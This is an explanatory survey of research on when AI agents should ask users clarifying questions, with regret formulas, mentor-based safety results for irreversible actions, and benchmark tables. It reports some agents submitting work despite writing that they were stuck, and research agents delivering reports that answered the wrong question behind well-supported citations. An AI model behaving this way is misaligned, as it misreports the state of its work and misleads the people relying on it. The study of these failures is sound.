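*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate exactly how much a missing fact matters. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. For each task, a solver (a program that finds the best plan for a precisely stated problem) can compare the best plans for different versions of the facts.

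A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. The researchers score a missing fact by its regret:

regret = minₓ max(loss of plan *x* if the fact is false, loss of plan *x* if it is true)

For each plan, the solver takes the larger of the two losses, then finds the plan where that loss is smallest. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the regret is zero and there is no reason to ask.

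Unlike the value of information, regret requires no probabilities. This helps when nobody knows how likely a fact is, but it also means that a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. An agent that asked about every fact with high regret might ask about many unlikely problems.

A question isn't worth asking if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does, even if the answer is bad news. In one task, an agent has to find the most profitable candy blend for a factory whose records lack the true prices of two ingredients. With both prices known, the best possible profit is $2,800. Without the true price of glucose syrup, the best profit appears to be $3,250, but the best blend is the same. The real profit is $450 lower than it appears whether or not the agent asks, so the regret from not asking is zero. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret from not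 asking about it is 0.093.

The importance of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles that pick up passengers, one missing fact is that the first vehicle must be back by 10:00. Its regret is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records but 0.007 if it also knows all the other missing facts. Under the same change, the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. Similarly, a legal hold might make no difference to an archiving job until the agent learns that "remove" means delete, when it becomes crucial. The method used by Dong and colleagues can miss facts like these because it values each question as though the agent had to act immediately after the answer.

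To test whether agents can tell which facts matter, Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with "twins". A twin, such as the second vehicle also having to be back early, sounds just as important but leaves the best plan unchanged. A simulated user had all the facts and sent up to 15 messages. The researchers had adjusted it to answer more like the 19 people in an earlier part of the study. The table gives the average loss of each agent's first plan when the agent could get the facts only from the user and when it was given them all at the start.

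| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

With all the facts, GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly. When it had to ask for them, its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58 percent of the tasks. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan, but also 32 to 41 percent of the twins. On most of the larger tasks, they showed no preference for the important facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions on each of these tasks and learned only 37 percent of what it needed.

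The test may make asking look harder than it is. The simulated user answers only questions about specific things, such as one vehicle or one customer, so "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. A real dispatcher might answer by mentioning a driver who has to leave early. The researchers needed this restriction because otherwise an agent could get all the facts with one question, but the restriction also gives the agent little chance of learning about something it hasn't thought of.

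An agent can still use the same idea to decide what to ask. Before it contacts the manager, it can list the accounts that count as old under each interpretation and compare the lists. The manager's answer hardly matters if the lists differ by three accounts that nobody uses, but it probably matters if they differ by 4,000.

The sessions with people also show that an agent may learn little from a person's response to a draft. After an agent submitted a wrong plan, 43 percent of people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it. Only 7 percent of an ordinary simulated user's replies did, so tests with such a user will overstate how much an agent learns by showing people a draft.

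### Asking when mistakes are irreversible

The agent could in theory learn the costs and probabilities from experience, but not if a single mistake could be irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice, so it needs help from somebody who already knows.

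In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent faces a long series of situations. In each one it can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Let μ_t be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

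regret = ∏ μ_t(mentor) − ∏ μ_t(agent)

If each step carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of completing 5,000 steps without one is less than 1 percent.

Plaut and colleagues first show that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. That means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many groups, so that what is safe in one group reveals nothing about the others. The agent asks too seldom to cover most of the groups, so it has to guess in those it misses. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

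The second result is positive but needs more assumptions. One is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Another, roughly, is that an agent could learn to imitate the mentor if no mistake were catastrophic. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give a method that brings both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks down to zero. The agent learns which action to take from the mentor's earlier answers. It asks at random from time to time, and also whenever its situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

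The guarantee can require a great many questions. With *n* numbers to describe each situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions in a million steps if one number is enough, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer. But describing a company's database and everyone who depends on it would take many more than ten numbers.

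The later paper with Liévano-Karim extends the positive result to agents that also have to do a job well. This matters because an agent could avoid all catastrophes by doing nothing useful. Under similar assumptions, the researchers prove that an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while needing less and less help, even though some of its actions are irreversible and it can never start over.

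Asking in unfamiliar situations differs from asking when unsure, because an agent may feel certain what "old" means and still notice that it has never deleted records for this company. The occasional random questions could even expose a misreading that the agent has no doubts about. It is hard, though, to decide which situations are similar. "Remove old log files" and "remove old customer accounts" are worded almost identically, but experience with one is a poor guide to the other. The agent in these proofs is also only as safe as its mentor, who shows it what to do, which is more than a manager does by answering a question about one word.

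### Where the calculation fails

The formula averages over the meanings on the agent's list, so a meaning that isn't on the list doesn't affect the result. If the agent has thought only of inactive accounts, it calculates that asking about "old" is worth zero minutes, even if there is a 20 percent chance that it is about to make a 600-minute mistake. The engineers at the water tank would also have calculated zero, since they saw only one way to test the water level.

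An agent could set aside some probability for meanings it hasn't thought of. If it reserves 1 percent, a question that would reveal any such meaning is worth 6 minutes before a deletion and 0.15 minutes before archiving. If asking takes 5 minutes, the agent would check with the manager before every deletion and hardly ever before archiving. This policy seems sensible, but it depends almost entirely on the choice of 1 percent.

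The agent may also assign the wrong probabilities to the meanings it does consider. In the experiments by Kobalczyk and colleagues, questions worked better when the agent treated all the possible animals as equally likely than when it used the language model's own probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical conditions, where mistakes are more serious.

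Rough probabilities are often good enough. Whether its chance of error is 5 percent or 25 percent, the agent should archive without asking but ask before deleting. It can calculate the break-even point from how bad an error would be compared with an unnecessary question, and then needs to judge only whether its chance of error is above or below that point. This is harder when the stakes are high, because the break-even point may be less than 1 percent, and few people or models can reliably tell a risk of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent.

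The weakest part of the calculation is probably its estimates of the burden of a question and the harm of a mistake. Five minutes is a guess at how much of the manager's time a question takes, and the real figure depends on when it arrives and what it interrupts. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, though a tenth question may well annoy a person more than the first. The harm from a mistake is just as uncertain, and it may fall on somebody else. If the agent deletes the wrong accounts, customers lose their records and service staff have to deal with the complaints, while the manager saves the five minutes. Adding these together in minutes assumes that everyone's time matters equally and that losing a record only wastes time, and the manager, the staff and the customers might not agree on that.

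## How well do today's agents judge when to ask?

In most tests, agents fail to ask many of the questions they need to ask, and tend to stop before they have learned everything the user could tell them. Some newer models do better, and in the two most recent tests, agents wrote much better software when they could ask first. But a language model plays the user in all the main tests, and studies with people suggest that these simulated users are unusually easy to work with.

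### How researchers build these tests

Researchers start with a task that agents can already do and remove necessary information from the instructions. They give the complete instructions to a simulated user, then compare how often the agent succeeds with the complete instructions, with the shortened ones, and with the shortened ones plus a chance to ask the user questions. If the rates are 80, 40 and 60 percent, the agent made up half of the 40-point drop by asking.

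*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 reports of software problems. GPT-4o summarized each report, leaving out details such as error messages and code. It also played the user, answering the agents' questions only from the full report. In one experiment, which required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full reports. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 54 percent.

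Success rates don't show whether an agent asked at the right time, because it may guess correctly without asking, or ask a good question and then write a faulty program. Researchers therefore also count *missed questions*, when the agent lacks something it needs and doesn't ask, and *needless questions*, when it asks despite having enough information or asks about something irrelevant. They need both counts because an agent can avoid all needless questions by never asking, and all missed ones by asking about everything.

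### Do agents ask when something is missing?

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya's team randomly gave each agent either the full report or the summary and let it decide whether to ask. In the mildest of three prompts, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Mild prompt: missed | Mild prompt: needless | Strong prompt: missed | Strong prompt: needless |
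|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If an agent asked at random, its two percentages for a given prompt would add up to about 100. Llama's add up to about 100 for both prompts, so the stronger prompt made it ask more often without making it better at choosing when. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less with the stronger prompt. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds with the stronger prompt.

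The summaries should have been easy to recognize because they were much less detailed than the full reports. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the program before asking could have been recorded as not asking.

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user about the details missing from their 285 shortened instructions. The table shows how often the agents used the tool, and how often at least one of three attempts succeeded without it and with it.

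| Model | MCP-Atlas: attempts with a question | MCP-Atlas: success | SWE-Bench Pro: attempts with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

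GPT-5.2 gained the most on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, but it also asked needless questions. It asked in 81 percent of its attempts, although agents could reliably fill 35 of the 100 gaps without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked about repairs but asked in 79 percent of its attempts at office tasks. It asked in only 23 percent of sessions on similar tasks in the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, so these rates depend heavily on the setup.

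The prompt can also make an agent more selective. When Pu's team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer its questions, it asked 266 in 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked only 124 but kept about two thirds of the improvement in its average score. The questions it dropped were therefore less useful on average, which suggests that it could tell to some extent which ones mattered.

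### Finding several gaps in one task

Pu and colleagues removed only one or two pieces of information from each instruction. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has three to five gaps in each of its 300 tasks. Half the tasks are software repairs, and half are questions to answer from a database. Some gaps are missing facts, such as how short a pit stop in a motor race must be to count as "quick". Others are ambiguous or contradictory instructions.

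Agents often couldn't discover a gap until they had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps in those tasks by asking when it could explore the databases, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at the databases would miss most of these gaps.

The researchers combine missed and needless questions in a single score. Recall, *R*, is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Precision, *P*, is the share of its questions that concern one of the gaps. The score is

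Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 8 percent. Its score is 14.5 percent, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

| Model and type of task | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
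| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 61% | 54% | 91% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 59% | 36% | 89% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 23% | 54% | 86% | 17% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 14% | 55% | 86% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, repair | 35% | 26% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, repair | 36% | 48% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, repair | 27% | 52% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, repair | 24% | 57% | 67% | 2% |

Success rates fell so far partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it resolves all four only 14 percent of the time. The table counts a task as a success if one of three attempts passed. The researchers also excluded gaps that an agent could fill by searching or guessing, so the test measures how agents handle serious gaps, but not whether they avoid asking about harmless ambiguities.

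In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty when they tested models on 419 programming puzzles with one to three details removed. They instructed the models to ask whenever a puzzle was ambiguous. When one detail was missing, the best model asked about it 30 percent of the time. When two were missing, the best model asked about both only 8 percent of the time.

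One of their measures rewards early questions about the missing details, using the same discount as the OntoAgent experiments. The other scores the number of rounds, *n*:

score = exp(−(n − K)² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 if the model takes *K* rounds and 0.5 if it is off by half of *K*, where *K* is the number of gaps plus one for the round in which the model writes the program. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with an average of 0.50. But this score means little by itself, because a model can get full marks by asking the right number of useless questions.

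The puzzles needed 1.65 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, many of them about something other than the missing information. More reasoning before answering didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 to ask. Its success rate rose from 49 to 50 percent on complete puzzles but fell from 38 to 34 percent when it had to find the gaps.

Not every deletion in this test created a real ambiguity. One puzzle starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence saying that there is always a card to remove, and a model wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed. They blame the missing sentence, but the starting stack of 100 cards was still in the puzzle description, so the model should have got this right without asking.

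### Questioning a client before building software

*SWE-Clar* comes closer to the work of a requirements analyst. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, and the clients paid at least $4,000 for each job. GPT-6 Astra worked out the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

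The agent can ask any number of questions before it builds anything. When it stops asking, the researchers start two separate runs from the conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, earning half a point for an incomplete answer. The runs are separate so that these questions don't give the agent hints while it builds.

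| Model | Score for understanding the client | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 39% |

The researchers also tested two of the weaker models without a client. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 percent of the tasks when it couldn't ask, 49 percent when it could, and 75 percent when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5, 39 and 71 percent, respectively. Asking therefore recovered between half and two thirds of what the models lost by starting with incomplete requirements.

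The agents stopped too early to recover the rest. When the questioning ended, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The instructions may have contributed by telling agents not to begin with a general questionnaire about the whole project. In the interview experiments, agents learned much more when they worked from a list of topics.

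Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents described it incorrectly 3 to 6 percent of the time. They also sometimes failed to implement requirements they understood. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should reject badly formed records, but its program converted an invalid empty record into a valid one and accepted it.

Letting the agents also ask questions while they worked didn't help. When they could alternate between asking and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna passed only 26 percent of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash only 13 percent, perhaps because they lost track of which assumptions were still current.

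### Vague users and users who change their minds

The client in SWE-Clar gives clear answers from fixed requirements. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more difficult users. Their benchmark, ReqClarifyBench, has 341 tasks in which someone wants a game, a small application or a website. The first request is about 13 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while the full document contains an average of 193 requirements.

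GPT-5.6 Sol simulated three kinds of user, modelled on the programmers' sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The expert had stable goals and answered precisely, the vague user described everything in broad terms, and the third user revised the requirements along the way. The agent could question each user for up to 20 rounds before writing a requirements document.

The researchers scored the document by giving 1 for each requirement it covered, 0 for each it omitted and −1 for each it contradicted, then taking the average. The table's last column shows the share of questions that clarified at least one requirement, averaged over the three users.

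| Model | Expert | Vague user | User who changes their mind | Useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents even though it had the lowest share of useful questions. It typically questioned the expert for two or three rounds and the vague user for 14 or 15, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three with all three users. A longer interview can lower the share of useful questions and still produce more information. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when it couldn't ask at all, so some of its lead came from better guesses. It may also have had an unfair advantage, because the same model played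 the user.

All six models wrote better documents when they could ask questions, and the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.49. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the software from the original request, from a document it had written without asking, and from documents it had written after questioning the users. Each type of software had its own scoring method, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

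| Software | From the request | From a document written without asking | From a document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small applications | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Writing the requirements down helped even when the agent had nobody to ask. This accounted for more of the improvement than the questions did for games, but less for the other two.

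These gains probably overstate what an agent would learn from an ordinary customer. The researchers reconstructed the requirements partly from the criteria for scoring the finished software. The simulated user answered from those requirements, so the agent could learn from its replies what the test would check.

### Not noticing, guessing and asking badly

An agent may fail to notice missing information, notice it but guess, or ask a bad question. Most of these tests can't distinguish the first two, because the agent doesn't ask in either case. Trinh and colleagues tried to separate them by having a language model classify more than 3,600 failures, based partly on the agents' written reasoning.

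The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing a gap in what they knew, and giving them a tool for asking people hardly changed this. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often, but in 45 percent of one class of its failures, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. These results are good evidence that agents sometimes notice a problem and don't ask, but weaker evidence that the GPT models noticed nothing, because an agent may not write down every doubt it has.

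Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that agents that search the literature and write reports often missed gaps in a question and, when they did recognize one, often went ahead without asking. Their reports matched the user's needs less well, but the sources they cited supported their claims about as well as before. A user who checked the citations would therefore be unlikely to notice that a report had answered the wrong question.

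When the prompt stressed asking, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped far fewer necessary questions without asking more needless ones. It may already have been noticing gaps and guessing, although the prompt may also have made it look more carefully.

Bad questions are easier to detect because researchers can read them. In Ambig-SWE, Llama asked overly general questions, such as whether there were "any existing workarounds". DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details the user was unlikely to know. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the program first and asked about what it couldn't find, so it learned nearly as much from 4 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.

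What counts as a bad question is less clear when the user is busy. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions. It flagged at least one fault in 97 percent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something. The most common fault was putting several questions in one message, but a manager might prefer one message with three questions to three separate interruptions.

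### Do newer models judge better?

Newer models often do better, but they have improved more clearly at learning from a conversation than at deciding to start one. With the mild prompt in Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44 percent of the necessary questions, compared with 81 percent for its predecessor. In the repair tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved only slightly more gaps than GPT-5.3-Codex. In the programming puzzles, GPT-5 wrote better programs than the older GPT-4o but asked fewer questions (0.70 per puzzle against 1.26).

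SWE-Clar includes the most recent models of any of these tests. GPT-6 Astra got full explanations of 249 hidden requirements, compared with 212 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, all the agents were told to question the client, so the results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have asked without that instruction.

### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

The simulated users in these tests have the answers, reply at once and never tire of questions. They can tell the agent only what is already in a document, whereas real customers also have tacit knowledge.

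In some ways, simulated users are harder to deal with than people. The one in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't concern a planted gap, whereas a colleague might offer a useful hint. In *ClarEval* (2026), the user is a script that looks for set words and phrases, so it could miss a good question that is worded unexpectedly.

Simulated users also make mistakes. In *SWE-Clar*, another model checked every simulated user's reply before the agent saw it and sent 561 of 4,418 back for revision. Of those 561, 46 percent changed from wrong to right, and 7.5 percent were wrong both before and after. About 300 first drafts were therefore wrong, or nearly 7 percent of all replies, not counting any errors the check missed.

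*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and expressed less real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

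Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look more successful than they are with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult shopping tasks but understated it on the hardest ones. An agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Differences that large could change the order of several models in the SWE-Clar table.

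A simulated user might also favour one of the agents, which is a particular concern when the same model plays both user and agent, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four methods of checking simulated users. None detected a user altered to give one agent more favourable feedback, even though the alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings.

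Few studies have tested clarifying questions with people. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) had ten participants help evaluate a system that asked about unclear programming tasks, then switched to simulated answers because tests with people were expensive and hard to repeat. In user studies for *Curiosity by Design* (2025), people strongly preferred a programming assistant that asked clarifying questions over ordinary assistants. But people may like being asked even when the questions don't improve the result, as the experiment with everyday decisions suggested.

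In the conversations with real Upwork clients behind SWE-Clar, some requirements were missing from the first request but came up later. On average, 69 percent of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation and 31 percent after that. The conversations don't show when the freelancers started building, but an agent that asks all its questions at the start could miss requirements that its client only thinks to mention later.

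## Can agents be trained or built to ask at the right time?

Training can make a language model ask more useful questions, and extra checks can stop an agent from asking many pointless ones. In one recent test, a method built on such checks doubled the share of necessary questions that agents asked. But most of these methods ignore how much harm a wrong guess would do, and better questions have not always led to much better work.

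### Why training can discourage questions

To make a model more helpful, developers commonly have people rank several possible next replies in a conversation, then train the model to write replies like the preferred ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models to guess rather than ask. A direct answer looks complete by itself, but a clarifying question helps only after the user has replied and the model has responded, which the people ranking the replies don't see.

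Automatic scoring can have the same effect. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides a program, but it also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other reply asks what the user wants. A language model rated the first reply more helpful, which would not teach a model to ask. A score for correct code would not either, because it gave both replies zero: the first program was wrong and the second reply contained no program.

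*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes current agents as "largely optimized for autonomous execution", which may explain why so many fail to ask. Outsiders can't check this explanation for most commercial models, but they can train a smaller model, change how it is scored during training, and see whether its questions improve.

### Scoring what a question leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi scored each clarifying question by the answers it led to. They took factual questions that people had answered in several different ways and simulated a user for each answer. The model wrote clarifying questions and a direct answer. Every simulated user replied to every clarifying question, and the model then answered the factual question using each reply. The researchers ranked the clarifying questions by the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If the direct answer satisfied just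 as many users as a clarifying question, they ranked the direct answer higher so that the model wouldn't learn to ask unnecessarily.

The table shows results for three small models on 1,960 test questions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when more simulated users get the answer they had in mind.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
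| To imitate example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then with scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then with scores for the whole exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring the whole exchange worked best for all three models, but some of the gain may be artificial. Llama 3 also improved from 31 to 43 on questions that had only one right answer and so needed no clarification. The simulated users already knew the answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but other replies could still hint at it, which a real user who didn't know the answer could not do.

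The models in the last three rows also asked a question every time. The training taught Llama 2 what to ask much better than when to ask. When it could choose whether to ask, it did so in 56 percent of cases and scored 24.3. Asking at random equally often would have scored 23.4.

Wu and colleagues use the same idea for longer conversations. They simulate the next few turns after each possible reply and give the reply a reward:

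reward = average over simulated conversations of [success + engagement − min(λ · tokens, 1)]

Success measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, and engagement is a language model's rating of the conversation. The last term is a penalty for how much the user has to read and write, and λ sets its size. In the text file example, this reward was much higher for the question than for the guess.

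Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 this way and compared it with the ordinary model and with one that was only prompted to ask. On simulated programming tasks, the trained model's programs passed 13 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for the ordinary model and 11 percent for the prompted one. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people each write a document with one of the three models. People using the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time than those using the ordinary one. The prompted model was the slowest because it often asked unnecessary questions.

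This is one of the few tests with people, but it made answering questions seem like little trouble. Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, whereas someone who hands a job to an agent may not expect any further conversation.

The trained model also asked more often in a different test, where it had to recognize ambiguous questions about a text. It missed 47 percent of the ambiguous questions, down from 84 percent before training, but asked needlessly about 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. The sum of the two error rates fell from 93 to 75, further below the 100 expected from asking at random, so the model got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

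### Which missing information matters?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, first measured which missing information hurts an agent most, and then trained a model to ask about it. They read experts' comments on 112 badly underspecified reports of software problems and found that six kinds of information were missing:

- what is going wrong, such as an error message
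- what should happen instead
- how to implement the solution
- outside material, such as a linked document
- the steps that reproduce the problem
- the software versions involved

GPT-5 removed one to three pieces of information from complete reports, and an agent attempted 700 of the shortened versions. The agent succeeded on 23.7 percent of them, compared with 43.8 percent of the complete reports.

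The researchers divided the loss among the six kinds using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 40 percent with the error message alone, 30 percent with the expected behaviour alone, and 60 percent with both. The error message adds 20 points if the agent gets it first and 30 if it gets it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The expected behaviour adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the whole gain of 40 points.

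With *n* kinds of information, the value of kind *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where *S* is any combination of the other kinds, |S| is how many it contains, and v(S) is the success rate with that combination. This is the average gain from adding *i* over every possible order.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information present, then calculated how much each kind changed the predictions. Error information changed them most (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Software versions and reproduction steps came next, ahead of expected behaviour (0.057) and outside material (0.036).

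This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap, as the researchers acknowledge. They also report that their statistical models were right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always predicting the more common result. But if only 23.7 percent of attempts succeeded, always predicting failure would have been right 76 percent of the time, so the models may be much less informative than the comparison suggests.

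The paper also argues that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but its figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour was missing from 65 percent of the badly underspecified reports and error information from 33 percent, while the table gives the reverse. If the table is right, error information was both the most important kind and the one most often missing.

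### Which questions can people answer?

A question about something important is useless if the person doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and a smaller model write questions about 500 shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the complete report but not in the shortened one.

Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" rather than "What is the optimal version?" It is also easier for a user to run a test and share the output than to describe the order in which hidden parts of a program run. When the models asked more questions, a smaller share of those questions were answerable, and the agent's success rate levelled off.

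The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions. Its reward is the average of four scores:

reward = ¼ (not already answered + specific to this report + answerable + relevant)

The first three are shares of the model's questions, and the last weights each question by the importance of the information it requests. A set of questions that fails one check gets no points for the later ones. This prevents the model from scoring points for answerability by asking about things the report already contains.

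The table shows how an agent did on 250 shortened reports when different models wrote the questions and a simulated user answered them.

| Questions from | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so the two are practically tied, but CLARITI needed about two fewer questions each time. About 26 percent of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked no questions at all.

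The agent solved 32 percent of the problems when trained without the reward for relevance, and only 24.4 percent when trained without the reward for answerability. The second drop is surprisingly large given that the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of it.

An analyst has the same two concerns, because a customer's time is limited and the customer may not know the answer. But an analyst learns what a particular person knows, and can ask the legal department about legal holds instead of the manager, whereas CLARITI learns what is in a typical report. CLARITI's priorities also come from software repairs, where error messages matter because they show where to look. An agent removing old customer accounts may have no error message to ask for.

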